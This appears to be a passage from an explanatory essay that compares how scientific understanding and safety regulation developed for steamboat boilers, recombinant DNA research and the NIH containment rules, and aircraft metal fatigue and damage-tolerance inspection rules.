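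The 1852 law created a federal inspection service with paid staff. Its inspectors had to test each boiler every year with water at one and a half times the working pressure. They could order changes, and they licensed engineers and pilots. The law required stamped iron plate, an adequate water supply and a safety valve in a locked case. Langlois and colleagues give the legal maximum pressure as 110 psi. Bernhardt (2008), in *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*, gives 150 psi and adds that inspectors were content if they could keep boats to 170.

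Averaging the yearly rates that Langlois and colleagues compiled for western rivers gives the following picture. A person-mile is one person carried one mile.

| Years | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–1838 | 34 | 286 |
| 1839–1852 | 9 | 88 |
| 1853–1860 | 2 | 28 |

These figures are uncertain because historians reconstructed both the traffic and the accidents from incomplete records. The early rates also depend on very few events, with only four explosions behind the 1825 figure. Deaths vary widely from year to year. The rates imply about 240 deaths in 1852, 10 in 1853, and more than 100 in both 1859 and 1860.

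Travel had also been getting safer per mile for decades before the 1852 law, which makes the law's effect harder to judge. A letter-writer in Scientific American recalled that disasters had constantly increased until the law was passed, and it may have felt that way as traffic grew. Langlois and colleagues projected the earlier trend forward and got an average of 6.4 explosions per billion person-miles for 1853 to 1860, while the actual figure was a little over 2. On that estimate, the trend explains about two-fifths of the improvement on the previous period, and something that changed around 1852 explains the rest. They found no effect from the 1838 law.

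The law is the most likely cause of the later change, but the statistics cannot date that change exactly, because placing the break in 1854 or 1856 also gives a significant, though weaker, result. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw thinks the inspectors "almost certainly" reduced the loss of life. *Not Originally Intended*, in the Claremont Review of Books, quotes and disputes this judgement.

### Knowledge or inspection?

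Langlois and colleagues suggest that federal research may have done more for safety than federal regulation, but the timing makes this hard to accept for the early years. The explosion rate had already fallen by almost three-quarters between the first two periods in the table, while the Institute's report, printed separately in only 500 copies, was little known on the rivers. The Commissioner of Patents gave it a much wider audience in 1849 by including long extracts in a report, of which the government printed 10,000 copies. Even then, not every engineer wanted such information. Bernhardt tells of one on the *Knoxville* who turned down a pamphlet on explosions in December 1850, saying he understood his business, on the same day that his boat blew up.

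Much of the early progress came from craftsmen. Most explosions happened at or near a dock, because the pumps that fed the boilers ran off the main engine and stopped when the boat did. Around 1850, a separate pump, nicknamed the "doctor", came into wide use and kept up the water level in the boilers while the boat was docked. Engineers knew from experience that low water and explosions went together, but could not explain why. Stronger wrought-iron boiler heads and better water gauges spread at about the same time.

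The law's yearly pressure test did not need the Institute's findings either. French inspectors already used it, and a Philadelphia committee had recommended testing boilers like gun barrels years before the experiments began. This black-box test could expose a weak plate or seam, but not whether an engineer would later let the water run low. Licensing and the rules on water supply dealt with that danger. Since one law introduced all these measures, nobody can say how much each contributed to the fall in explosions. Liability seems to have mattered least, since explosions fell even though the 1852 law dropped the presumption of negligence.

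The safety device that owed most to the scientists did badly. Bache believed that such a device should respond to heat rather than pressure, and he encouraged the inventor Cadwallader Evans to build an alarm around the melting alloy. By 1855 the Treasury had put Evans's "safety guard" on hundreds of boats. Engineers complained that it was unreliable and that it took control of the machinery away from them, and by the early 1860s they had forced it out of use. Knowing that heat weakened iron was useful, but it didn't ensure that a device based on that knowledge would work on a dirty, shaking boat.

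The Institute's clearest contribution was probably to rule out bad explanations. An owner who believed that hydrogen caused boiler explosions could treat a disaster as a freak accident. Once low water, weak iron and excessive pressure were the accepted causes, lawmakers had specific things to regulate.

### The boiler code

Factory boilers on land remained largely outside this system. Insurance companies, which had to pay when a boiler burst, sent their own inspectors. *Steam*, a boiler maker's handbook, reports that one American insurer's inspectors had found 24,944 cracks at or near riveted seams, 11,259 of them already dangerous.

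In March 1905 a boiler exploded at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. The building collapsed and burned, and 58 people died. A crack had grown where two plates overlapped and inspectors could not see it, through the same gradual process that later broke aircraft. Massachusetts passed a boiler law in 1907, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) completed a model code in 1914, which states and cities could adopt as law.

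The code made the hoop-stress formula into a rule. It multiplied the strength of the plate *S* by its thickness *t* and by the efficiency of the seam *E*, then divided by the boiler's radius *R* and a safety factor of 5:

maximum pressure = *StE* / 5*R*

For the riverboat boiler, with *S* at 50,000 psi and *E* at 0.56, this gives (50,000 × 0.25 × 0.56) / (5 × 21), or about 67 psi. Riverboat engineers had commonly run such boilers at 175 to 200 psi. The code also banned lengthwise overlapping seams on large boiler shells. An overlap keeps the shell from being perfectly round, so the plate bends slightly whenever the pressure changes. Understanding this mechanism made it possible to remove a defect that inspectors had no good way to see.

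### The five questions

1. **Which came first?** Newcomen's, Watt's and the first Cornish high-pressure engines all came before Carnot's theory. Diesel's engine came after it. On the control side, safety valves and pressure tests came before the Franklin Institute's experiments, and the 1852 law and the ASME code came after.

2. **Would the gain have come anyway?** The gains up to the 1840s did come without thermodynamics. Other inventors were already working on engines that burned fuel inside the cylinder, so something like Diesel's would probably have appeared eventually, but they had less reason to aim for such high compression. Boilers were also getting safer before the Institute's findings reached many engineers.

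3. **Did control need the mechanism?** Testing, experience and enforceable rules account for most of the gain on the rivers. Strength calculations and knowledge of how seams cracked mattered more by 1914. Thermodynamics contributed very little to boiler safety at any stage.

4. **Who had reason to use the finding?** Cornish mine owners paid for every bushel of coal, so they paid for information about engines. William Fairbairn, a Scottish engineer who worked in Manchester, helped to found an association there in 1855 that copied the Cornish reports and covered safety as well as fuel, but Nuvolari notes that few steam users joined. Steamboat owners had weaker reasons to spend money on safety, and in 1838 Congress left the inspectors dependent on their fees. Control improved when inspectors had independent pay and the power to order changes.

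5. **How long did it take?** About seventy years separate Carnot's book from Diesel's engine. The Institute's report influenced a weak law within two years and a stronger one after sixteen, and factory boilers waited until the twentieth century for a common code. For most of that time legislators already had workable recommendations, and they usually acted on them only after another disaster.

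## Recombinant DNA and the safety rules of the 1970s

The biologists who learned to move genes between species in the early 1970s asked for limits on their own work before it had harmed anyone, whereas lawmakers regulated steam boilers only after years of deadly explosions. The biologists' technique, recombinant DNA, joins pieces of DNA from different sources and gets a living cell to copy the result. It came out of unrelated research on why viruses that thrive in one strain of bacteria often fail in another.

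### How bacteria cut up viruses

*Looking Back*, a history of enzymes, dates the puzzle to 1952, when Salvador Luria and Giuseppe Bertani studied viruses that infect the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Viruses grown in one strain of the bacterium grew poorly in a second. After growing in the second strain, they grew well there but poorly in the first. According to *Type I restriction enzymes and their relatives*, mutation could not explain this because one cycle of growth in the previous host reversed the change.

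In the early 1960s Werner Arber and Daisy Dussoix found evidence that bacteria cut up foreign DNA and protect their own by attaching small chemical tags to it. A virus that escapes the cutting gets copied with its new host's tags, which protect it in that strain from then on.

Restriction enzymes do the cutting. Matthew Meselson isolated one in 1968, but it did not cut at a fixed place. In 1970 Hamilton Smith came across a more useful kind, which cut only at a particular short sequence. His laboratory had put virus DNA into bacteria and could not get it back. As he recalls in a lecture quoted in *Type II restriction endonucleases*, his group then added bacterial extract to two DNA solutions. The one with virus DNA grew thinner as an enzyme cut up the long molecules, while the one with the bacterium's own DNA stayed thick.

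Another such enzyme, EcoRI, cuts DNA wherever the sequence GAATTC occurs. DNA has four letters, so a given sequence of six turns up by chance about once in every 4⁶ = 4,096 letters. *E. coli* has about 4.6 million letters, so we would expect over a thousand sites, and a bacterium that makes EcoRI has to protect all of its own sites. The monkey virus SV40 has about 5,200 letters and a single site, so biologists could use EcoRI to open its loop of DNA at a known point.

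### Cut, join, insert, copy

Many bacteria carry plasmids, small loops of DNA separate from the chromosome. A typical experiment uses one as a carrier:

1. **Cut.** A restriction enzyme opens the plasmid and cuts another organism's DNA at the same sequence.
2. **Join.** EcoRI leaves a short single strand at each cut end. These strands match, so the pieces stick together, and a second enzyme seals them.
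3. **Insert.** Bacteria take up the combined plasmid.
4. **Copy.** Each time a bacterium divides, both daughter cells inherit the plasmid. Thirty rounds of division turn one cell into about a billion.

Talbot (1983), in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, puts the foreign share of the resulting bacterium's DNA at less than one part in a thousand, so the bacterium is hardly a hybrid.

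*Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) shows how early people saw the possible uses. In 1969 Peter Lobban, a graduate student at Stanford, proposed making human hormones in bacteria. Paul Berg's laboratory in the same department joined DNA from the virus SV40 to bacterial DNA in 1971 and published the result in 1972. Janet Mertz, a student of Berg's, and her colleague Ronald Davis then discovered that the enzyme EcoRI leaves sticky ends on the DNA it cuts, which made joining far easier. Their enzyme came from Herbert Boyer in San Francisco. In *Wonderful Life*, an interview with Gitschier, he recalls that his laboratory handed over "enough enzyme to last a lifetime". In March 1973, Boyer and Stanley Cohen joined two plasmids that carried resistance to antibiotics and got *E. coli* to copy them. By October they and John Morrow, another of Berg's students, had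 done the same with frog DNA.

### The call for a pause

Mertz could have been the first to put recombinant DNA into bacteria. In 1971 she told a summer course that she planned to put SV40 genes into *E. coli*. SV40 can cause tumours in animals and *E. coli* lives in the human gut, so the instructor, Robert Pollack, urged Berg to stop. Berg saw no real danger at first, but he suspended the work that winter. At a meeting in 1972, someone asked Mertz whether she had put her newly joined DNA into bacteria, and she replied that she had sterilised it instead. Pollack had some reason to worry about leaks, because blood tests later showed that everybody in Berg's laboratory had been exposed to SV40, though nobody had fallen ill.

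Cohen and Boyer's success made the question urgent. Scientists who heard about it at a conference in June 1973 asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and Berg chaired the resulting committee. In July 1974 its members published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. *Trust in Science* describes these as giving plasmids genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in a cell.

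On 24–27 February 1975 (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*), about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They recommended that most experiments go ahead, with precautions proportionate to the estimated risk. Critics cited by Yi object that the meeting treated safety as a technical matter for scientists and left out wider ethical and social questions.

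### The guidelines of 1976

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, turned these recommendations into detailed rules in June 1976. The rules banned some experiments, including work with genes for the most potent toxins and any release of altered organisms into the environment. All other experiments required a combination of two kinds of containment.

Physical containment had four levels. P1 was an ordinary microbiology laboratory, P3 added an inward flow of air, and at P4 scientists worked through gloves in airtight cabinets. Biological containment meant using bacteria and plasmids that were unlikely to survive or spread if they escaped. Its lowest level, EK1, used the standard laboratory strain *E. coli* K-12. EK2 required a deliberately weakened strain that had passed laboratory tests, and EK3 required further tests in animals or people.

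The rules for random fragments of an organism's DNA show how the two combined:

| Source of the DNA | Minimum containment |
|---|---|
| Humans and other primates | P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3 |
| Other mammals, birds | P3 with EK2 |
| Cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 with EK2 |
| Plants | P2 with EK1 |
| Harmless bacteria that already swap genes with *E. coli* | P1 with EK1 |

One reason for the order was that tissue from our closest relatives is more likely to contain viruses that can infect us. Embryonic tissue, which has had less chance to pick up viruses, got a lower level. But nobody had measured most of these risks. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) calls the hazards speculative and states that confidence in the rules rested essentially on scientists' judgement.

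The NIH guidelines bound only institutions that received federal money. Congress considered 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 and passed none, so private companies could choose whether to comply. Some places made their own rules. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the higher-risk work at Harvard and MIT while a board of residents, including a nurse and the owner of a heating-oil business, heard more than 75 hours of testimony. The board let the research go ahead under the guidelines with a few additions.

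### Chi-1776

EK2 required a bacterium that would die outside the laboratory. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama and a member of the committee that drafted the guidelines, set out to make one from K-12. Curtiss, in *Modified microorganisms and method of preparing and using same*, the patent on the result, describes a strain called chi-1776 with several separate weaknesses:

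- **Cell wall.** It could not make diaminopimelic acid (DAP), a component of its wall. If it tried to grow without a supply of DAP, it burst.
- **DNA.** It could not make thymine, one of DNA's four letters, and without a supply it died and its DNA broke down.
- **Bile and detergents.** Its outer membrane let in bile salts, which would kill it in the gut, and detergents, which it would meet in sewage.
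- **Light.** It could not properly repair damage from ultraviolet light. Under a desk lamp with two fluorescent tubes, 0.07% of its cells survived a test that 6% of a related strain's cells survived.

Mutations can reverse, so Curtiss preferred to delete whole stretches of DNA or to disable the same function with two separate mutations. If each of two independent mutations reversed in one cell in ten million, both would reverse in only one cell in 100 trillion.

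The first version was supposed to need DAP, but it grew in media without any and survived a trip through a rat's intestine. This was partly because the bacteria could coat themselves in a slime called colanic acid, which helped them survive without a proper cell wall. Curtiss removed the slime and disabled DAP production a second time, but the bacteria still came out of the rat alive. Lack of DAP kills only growing cells, and six hours inside the rat was too short to kill them all.

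Sensitivity to bile then appeared as a side effect when Curtiss's team transferred a gene for making an amino acid. Curtiss only later traced it to changes in the outer membrane. Even descendants of chi-1776 that had regained some resistance to bile failed to survive in rats. Knowing the mechanism had suggested which parts to disable, but Curtiss needed tests in rats to find out that his first choices were not enough.

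### The survival standard

*Appendix I. Biological Containment*, from a later edition of the guidelines, states the EK2 standard: under laboratory conditions meant to imitate nature, no more than one host cell in 10⁸ may keep the inserted DNA going, either by surviving or by passing it on. Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, expected a laboratory accident to involve a few hundred or a few thousand bacteria. For 1,000 cells that just met the standard, the expected number of successes is

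1,000 × 10⁻⁸ = 0.00001

or one success in 100,000 such accidents. The same rate is less reassuring for large volumes. Chi-1776 grew to about 800 million cells per millilitre at most, so ten litres could hold 8 × 10¹² cells, of which 80,000 might succeed. The 1976 rules set a limit of ten litres for DNA known to make harmful products.

Gene transfer was harder to prevent than survival. A plasmid that cannot move to another cell by itself can still be transferred if its host first acquires a plasmid that can. Curtiss's team ran more than 500 mating experiments and found that chi-1776 picked up such mobile plasmids at rates from one in ten to less than one in a billion, depending on the type of plasmid. The high rates came from ideal conditions, though, and mating was about 10,000 times less productive at the density of *E. coli* in the gut. By January 1977 NIH had certified chi-1776 as EK2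 for use with two particular plasmids.

The bacterium was difficult to work with. It took 50 to 60 minutes to double in rich broth, compared with about 42 for a related strain. After ten hours of unrestricted growth, a culture that doubled every 55 minutes would have only about a tenth as many cells as one that doubled every 42. *DSM 3804*, its entry in the German strain collection DSMZ, lists five nutrients it must be given, along with its sensitivity to ordinary body temperature and traces of detergent. Even so, a Harvard team used it to clone a rat insulin gene in 1978, and it was also used in industry. But according to *Safety by design*, scientists eventually abandoned it for strains that were easier to handle. Many of those strains also cannot make some essential nutrient, partly because this helps researchers select the cells they want.

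Chi-1776 also had advantages for research. Its fragile wall made it easy to break open, and it took up foreign DNA readily. To make this uptake easier, Curtiss had removed its restriction enzymes, the bacterial defence that biologists had adopted as tools for cutting DNA.

### Why NIH relaxed the rules

In June 1977 experts met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, and agreed that K-12 was harmless and that adding recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. In December 1978 NIH revised the guidelines, lowering the required containment for most experiments and exempting some entirely. It then made further changes about every three months. *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* notes that by 1982 laboratory work had proved generally safe and the NIH committee's role was shrinking.

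The best-known risk experiment used polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily. NIH scientists led by Malcolm Martin and Wallace Rowe put its DNA into K-12 and gave the bacteria to mice in a maximum-containment laboratory. Bacteria with a single copy of the viral DNA did not infect the mice. Some mice became infected after injections of DNA with two copies joined end to end, though the virus itself was far more infectious. Most biologists found the results reassuring, but critics replied that the experiment had created a new, if inefficient, route to infection.

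There is a good case that better understanding justified the relaxation. K-12 had been grown in laboratories since the 1920s, and Singer had reported in 1977 that it does not usually establish itself in a healthy bowel. By 1983, Talbot could cite more than ten years of experiments and millions of clones without a demonstrated hazard. He worked for NIH and was defending its decisions, but the record since then has supported him. The relaxation was also selective. The University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026) lists most cloning in K-12 as exempt, but not cloning of DNA from the more dangerous groups of pathogens.

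The first evidence for commercial pressure is the timing. Stanford applied for a patent on the technique in November 1974, three months before Asilomar, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Stanford argued that a patent would help it enforce safe practice, but Yi finds little evidence that the technology was effectively regulated in the race that followed. During that race, a University of California team broke the NIH rules while cloning an insulin gene. The historian Susan Wright has argued that the experts at the meetings concentrated on whether K-12 could start an epidemic and paid too little attention to other risks, such as those to laboratory workers. NIH did not propose its formal programme of risk experiments until April 1979, four months after the first major relaxation of the rules.

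The programme therefore cannot have justified the 1978 revision, which relied on expert consensus and earlier knowledge of K-12. Pressure from industry and from university scientists, who also disliked rules that slowed them down, probably affected how quickly NIH acted. But pressure alone does not explain why NIH relaxed the rules most for a well-studied, feeble bacterium and kept stricter ones for dangerous pathogens. The 1978 revision also put more outsiders on the oversight committees, which is hard to explain if NIH's aim was to help industry.

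### Insulin

At the time, diabetics depended on insulin from the pancreases of pigs and cattle. In September 1978, three months before NIH relaxed the rules, Genentech and its partners announced that they had made human insulin in bacteria. They avoided the strictest containment because they had built the genes chemically instead of taking them from human cells. A Harvard team that wanted to use human DNA had to travel to a high-security laboratory in England. The rules influenced how researchers tried to make human insulin but did not stop them from making it.

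Large-scale production needed tanks far bigger than ten litres. Companies voluntarily asked NIH for permission, and NIH approved their plans for insulin and several other proteins. US regulators approved the insulin for sale in 1982 under drug laws that had developed separately from the recombinant DNA rules.

### CRISPR

A second bacterial defence, CRISPR, led to another tool for changing DNA. Gitschier (2014), in *The Inventiveness of Nature*, notes that biologists discovered it about 50 years after restriction. Bacteria store short pieces of viral DNA between repeated sequences and copy them into guide molecules, which direct an enzyme to cut matching viral DNA.

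| Year | Step | Years since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Japanese researchers report unexplained repeats in *E. coli* | – |
| 2005 | Three groups find that the DNA between repeats matches viruses | 18 |
| 2007 | Experiments show that it protects bacteria | 2 |
| 2012 | Biochemists direct the enzyme Cas9 to chosen sequences | 5 |
| 2013 | Several groups edit DNA in human cells | 1 |
| 2023 | Britain and the United States approve a treatment for sickle-cell disease | 10 |

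Most of the time between the discovery of CRISPR repeats and their use in gene editing passed before anyone knew what the repeats were for. Once biologists understood that the Cas9 enzyme finds its target by matching a sequence, they could supply their own. The same knowledge helps with control, because researchers can search a genome for near-matches where the enzyme might cut by mistake.

Scientists again called for restraint, this time in editing human embryos that would grow into people. *Trust in Science* compares the sequence of informal talks, a published letter and a conference to the earlier one. Voluntary restraint was less successful than in the 1970s. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose DNA he had edited.

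### The five questions

1. **Which came first?** The explanation of restriction came about ten years before recombinant DNA, and the explanation of CRISPR came before gene editing. The NIH rules followed the first cloned genes by three years but came before any commercial product.

2. **Would the gain have come anyway?** Cohen and Boyer probably brought gene cloning forward by months rather than years, since Mertz already had suitable DNA in June 1972 and chose not to use it. Without any research on restriction, biologists would have had no practical way to cut DNA at chosen places, and the delay would have been much longer. CRISPR made less difference in this respect, because slower and costlier methods of gene editing already existed.

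3. **Did control need the mechanism?** Sealed cabinets and air flow came from existing work with dangerous germs and needed no knowledge of recombinant DNA. Chi-1776 did depend on detailed knowledge of how bacteria build walls and copy DNA. Testing was still essential, because the early versions looked safe on paper and survived in rats.

4. **Who had reason to use the finding?** Nearly every molecular biologist wanted the technique for research, and drug companies soon wanted it for production. Many of the same scientists also wanted safeguards, for their own protection and to avoid harsher laws. NIH could enforce its rules because it controlled their grants, but it had no such hold over private companies.

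5. **How long did it take?** From Luria and Bertani's observation to the first cloned genes took 21 years, and an approved drug took another nine. On the control side, the call for a pause came about a year after Cohen and Boyer's experiment and federal guidelines came after three. Boiler safety took decades longer, even with thousands of deaths to prompt it.

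## Metal fatigue and aircraft inspection rules

A metal part can carry a load safely once and still break after carrying it ten thousand times, because each loading makes small cracks grow a little. Engineers had studied this process, called fatigue, for about a century by 1954, when it destroyed two airliners in three months. As with steamboats, new rules followed the deaths, but aviation regulators could eventually base theirs on a calculation of how fast a hidden crack would grow.

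### The Comet in the water tank

In May 1952 the British de Havilland Comet became the first jet airliner to carry passengers. It cruised above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners, so its cabin had to hold an unusually large pressure difference of 8.25 psi. On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people aboard. The airline suspended flights, and a committee concluded that fire was the most likely cause. After many modifications, Comets returned to service on 23 March. On 8 April another broke up near Naples with 21 people aboard, and the British government withdrew the aircraft's certificate.

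The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) describes how investigators found the cause. Arnold Hall, director of the Royal Aircraft Establishment (RAE) at Farnborough, decided to pressurise a whole Comet repeatedly until it failed. His staff put the fuselage in a tank and flooded both, so that the weight of the water inside would not distort the cabin. They then pumped more water into the cabin to simulate the pressure of a flight and bent the wings with jacks to simulate gusts. They used water because it hardly compresses, so a burst would be mild, whereas a cabin filled with compressed air would have exploded like a 500-pound bomb and destroyed the evidence.

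This Comet had already made 1,230 pressurised flights. After another 1,830 simulated flights in the tank, or 3,060 in all, its cabin split open from the corner of a window. The tank test did not reproduce some sources of vibration, and the head of RAE's structures department suggested that 3,060 flights there might equal about 2,500 in service. The Elba aircraft had made 1,290 flights and the Naples aircraft only 900. Fatigue could still explain both crashes, because the lives of supposedly identical structures under high stress can differ by a factor of nine or more.

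The chief technical officer of the British certification board told the inquiry that the tank test by itself showed only that fatigue was possible. The wreckage made the case much stronger. An Italian fishing boat had brought up a piece of the Elba aircraft's cabin roof that had signs of fatigue at a bolt hole beside a window.

### What the earlier tests missed

De Havilland had tested the Comet's cabin harder than the law required, taking two large sections to twice the working pressure. The company and the certification board believed that a cabin which survived this would never fail from fatigue. In 1953, as doubts grew, de Havilland pressurised the front section about 18,000 times before a crack at a window corner ended the test. It expected a Comet to make about 10,000 flights, so the margin looked ample.

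After the tank test, RAE measured the strain near a window and estimated that the stress at the corner was 43,000 psi. The alloy broke at about 65,000 psi. De Havilland had calculated 28,000 psi, but that was an average over two or three inches of skin. The company objected that, by RAE's figures, De Havilland's own test at double pressure would have put 86,000 psi on the corner, which had not broken.

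The reason was that the strength test had permanently stretched the metal at the corner. When the pressure came off, the surrounding metal sprang back and squeezed the stretched part, which lowered the stress there in every later pressurisation. This made the test section more resistant to fatigue than any Comet in service. The inquiry considered this at least a partial explanation. A stiff bulkhead near the section's windows may also have changed the stresses. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, British rules from 1956 required a fatigue test on a complete cabin that had not undergone strength tests.

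### How a crack grows

The tank test showed that Comets cracked early, but it gave no general way to calculate how long a cracked part would last. Engineers developed that method, called fracture mechanics, in three steps over about forty years.

A. A. Griffith took the first step around 1920, also at Farnborough, when he tried to explain why glass breaks at a small fraction of the stress that its atomic bonds should withstand. In a wide sheet under a stress σ, a crack of length 2*a* running across the direction of the pull relaxes the material around it and releases stored elastic energy. The energy released per unit of thickness is πσ²*a*²/*E*, where *E* is the stiffness of the material. Making the crack's two surfaces takes 4*a*γ per unit of thickness, where γ is the energy needed per unit of area.

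The energy released rises with the square of the crack's length, while the cost rises only in proportion to it. Beyond a certain length, each further bit of growth releases more energy than it uses, and the crack runs. Setting the two rates equal gives the breaking stress:

σ = √(2*E*γ / π*a*)

A crack four times as long therefore halves the strength of the sheet.

Griffith's formula works for glass but badly underestimates metals, because metal stretches permanently ahead of a crack and this absorbs far more energy than making new surfaces. In the 1950s George Irwin of the US Naval Research Laboratory found a way around the problem. He showed that a single number, the stress intensity factor, describes how severe the stresses are near the tip of a crack:

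*K* = σ√(π*a*)

(Other shapes need a correction factor.) The sheet breaks when *K* reaches a critical value, called the material's toughness. Engineers can measure toughness on a small sample and apply the result to a large structure.

Irwin's number says when a crack will run, but a fatigue crack spends most of its life growing slowly. In the early 1960s Paul Paris, an American engineer who had worked at Boeing, proposed that growth in each loading cycle depends on the range Δ*K* through which the stress intensity rises and falls. The usual form of the Paris law is

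d*a*/d*N* = *C*(Δ*K*)^*m*

where *N* is the number of cycles. *C* and *m* come from fitting the formula to tests on each material, with *m* often between 3 and 4 for metals. Paris did not derive the law from what atoms do at the crack tip. It is a regularity that holds over a useful range of crack sizes.

### Calculating an inspection interval

Take a sheet of aluminium alloy in which each flight raises the stress from zero to 150 megapascals (MPa), about half the stress at the Comet's window corner. Let *m* be 4 and *C* be 5 × 10⁻¹², with lengths in metres, and let the toughness be 40 MPa√m. These are round figures for illustration. Adding up the growth over all the flights gives

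*N* = (1/*a*₀ − 1/*a*c) / (*C*π²Δσ⁴)

where *a*₀ is half the crack's length at the start and *a*c is half its length when the sheet breaks. Irwin's formula puts *a*c at (40/150)²/π metres, or 22.6 mm.

If the sheet leaves the factory with a crack 2.54 mm long, so that *a*₀ is 1.27 mm, it will last about 29,750 flights. If inspectors can reliably find a crack only once it is 12.7 mm long, replacing *a*₀ with 6.35 mm gives the time they have to find it before the sheet breaks, about 4,540 flights. Inspecting every 2,270 flights gives them two chances to find it.

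The fourth power makes the result very sensitive to stress:

| | 150 MPa | 180 MPa |
|---|---|---|
| Half-length at which the sheet breaks | 22.6 mm | 15.7 mm |
| Flights from factory to fracture | 29,750 | 13,970 |
| Flights from detectable crack to fracture | 4,540 | 1,810 |
| Inspection interval | 2,270 | 910 |

Raising the stress by 20% cuts the life by more than half and the inspection interval by 60%. In practice, engineers also have to allow for loads that vary and inspectors who miss cracks.

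### From safe life to damage tolerance

The Comet's designers followed the "safe life" approach, in which engineers estimate how many flights a part can make without cracking and the operator replaces it before it reaches that number. The FAA (2011) calls this "safety-by-retirement". After the Comet crashes, makers of large airliners turned to fail-safe design, in which a broken part's neighbours take over its load, or straps stop a running crack. They tested these designs by experiment, for instance by driving blades into fuselages, because fracture mechanics was not yet advanced enough to check them by calculation.

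In *Threats to Aircraft Structural Safety*, a history for the US Air Force, Tiffany, Gallagher and Babish (2010) credit fail-safe design with the greatest improvement in airliners' structural safety. Tiffany had spent more than five decades developing methods based on crack growth, so he had no obvious reason to favour the older fail-safe approach.

The Air Force kept the safe-life approach longer, partly because it thought combat aircraft could not carry the extra weight of fail-safe structure. It tested whole aircraft for four times their intended life, but assumed that aircraft left the factory without flaws. One F-5 fighter design passed 16,000 hours of testing, but an aircraft of that design later failed in service after 1,900 hours because of a tool mark.

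On 22 December 1969 an F-111, a new swing-wing bomber, lost its left wing on a training flight after little more than 100 hours in the air. *Milestone Case Histories in Aircraft Structural Integrity* (Wanhill, Molent and Barter, 2016) reports that the wing was carrying less than half its design load. Factory inspectors had missed a flaw about 23 mm long and 6 mm deep in a steel fitting, and the fitting broke after the flaw had grown only slightly.

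The Air Force could not count on inspectors to find the small flaws that were dangerous in this steel, so it used fracture mechanics to design a load test. It cooled each F-111 to −40 °C and loaded it heavily. Steel is less tough when cold, so a smaller flaw would break it. Any aircraft that survived could have no flaw above a known size, and engineers could calculate how long a flaw of that size would take to become dangerous. The Air Force repeated the test every 1,500 flight hours at first and every 3,000 later.

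The Air Force's 1974 requirements made designers assume that every aircraft was flawed from the start, typically with a crack of 0.05 inches (1.27 mm) at the corner of a bolt hole. Under this approach, called damage tolerance, designers had to show that such a crack could not cause failure within two inspection periods, or within two service lives if nobody could inspect the part. The starting size was partly a convention, meant to stand in for burrs, scratches and badly drilled holes, but a study of 12 Air Force fleets had found that more than 56% of fatigue cracks began at manufacturing or material defects. Tiffany and his co-authors write that structural losses of military aircraft fell greatly afterwards.

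### What the law could require

Civil regulators had their own reasons to change. On 14 May 1977, a Boeing 707 freighter of the British airline Dan-Air lost half its tailplane while approaching Lusaka in Zambia. The tailplane was supposed to be fail-safe, but Wanhill and colleagues explain that inspectors could not see a crack in the main member until the member broke, and the remaining structure failed before anyone could notice the break. According to the FAA's *Boeing 707-300*, a change meant to strengthen the tailplane had also increased its fatigue loads.

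The crash reinforced a change that had begun by November 1976, when the FAA announced a review of its fatigue rules. Dougherty (1978), in *Recognition of Damage*, attributed the resulting amendments to technical progress as well as experience in service. From 1978, new types of airliner had to meet damage-tolerance requirements. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Damage—tolerance and fatigue evaluation of structure* now requires a manufacturer to show that fatigue, corrosion, manufacturing defects and accidental damage will not cause a catastrophic failure during the aircraft's operational life.

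A regulator could thus demand, along with a test result, a calculation of how large a crack might go unseen, how fast it would grow, and when somebody had to look for it. The same method worked on aircraft already in service. According to the FAA's *Airworthiness standards*, operators of most large airliners have had to run such inspection programmes since the 1980s.

Tiffany and colleagues complain that the 1978 amendment accidentally dropped the explicit requirement for fail-safe design. They think the law should have kept it, because inspections are unreliable and some damage, such as a hole made by a broken engine, is far larger than any crack a designer would assume.

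### The Aloha accident

On 28 April 1988 a Boeing 737 of Aloha Airlines lost about 5.5 metres of its cabin roof in flight over Hawaii. A flight attendant died, but the crew landed the aircraft. It was 19 years old and had made 89,680 flights, mostly short ones between islands in warm, salty air.

Boeing had glued and riveted the overlapping skin panels, intending the glue to spread the load. Moisture got into poorly bonded joints and the glue failed, leaving the rivets to carry the load. Their sunken heads sat in holes with knife-thin edges, and cracks started at many of these holes at once. A calculation for one crack assumes sound metal ahead of it, but here each crack ran towards another, so they joined quickly. The straps that should have stopped them had also come unglued.

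Boeing had warned about the joints in bulletins in 1972, 1974 and 1987, and the FAA had ordered inspections in 1987. Thomas Swift, a specialist in aircraft fatigue, had described the danger of many small cracks less than a year before the accident. Wanhill and his co-authors conclude that proper maintenance could have found the damage. Predicting the danger correctly was of little use if the airline did not inspect properly.

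The accident also led regulators back towards retirement dates. The FAA's *Aging Airplane Program* (2010) required manufacturers to set a "limit of validity" for large airliners, beyond which their engineering data no longer support the maintenance programme. An aircraft may not fly past this limit, although anyone may apply for an extension, according to AIN's *FAA Issues Final Transport Category Fatigue Rule* (2010).

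### Lighter and longer-lived aircraft

Designers can use the same equations to make an aircraft cheaper or lighter. In the worked example, a designer who accepts a stress of 180 MPa instead of 150 can make the skin about 17% thinner, but the aircraft then needs inspecting every 910 flights instead of every 2,270. The Comet inquiry had called for more research so that designers could achieve the "lightest possible safe structure".

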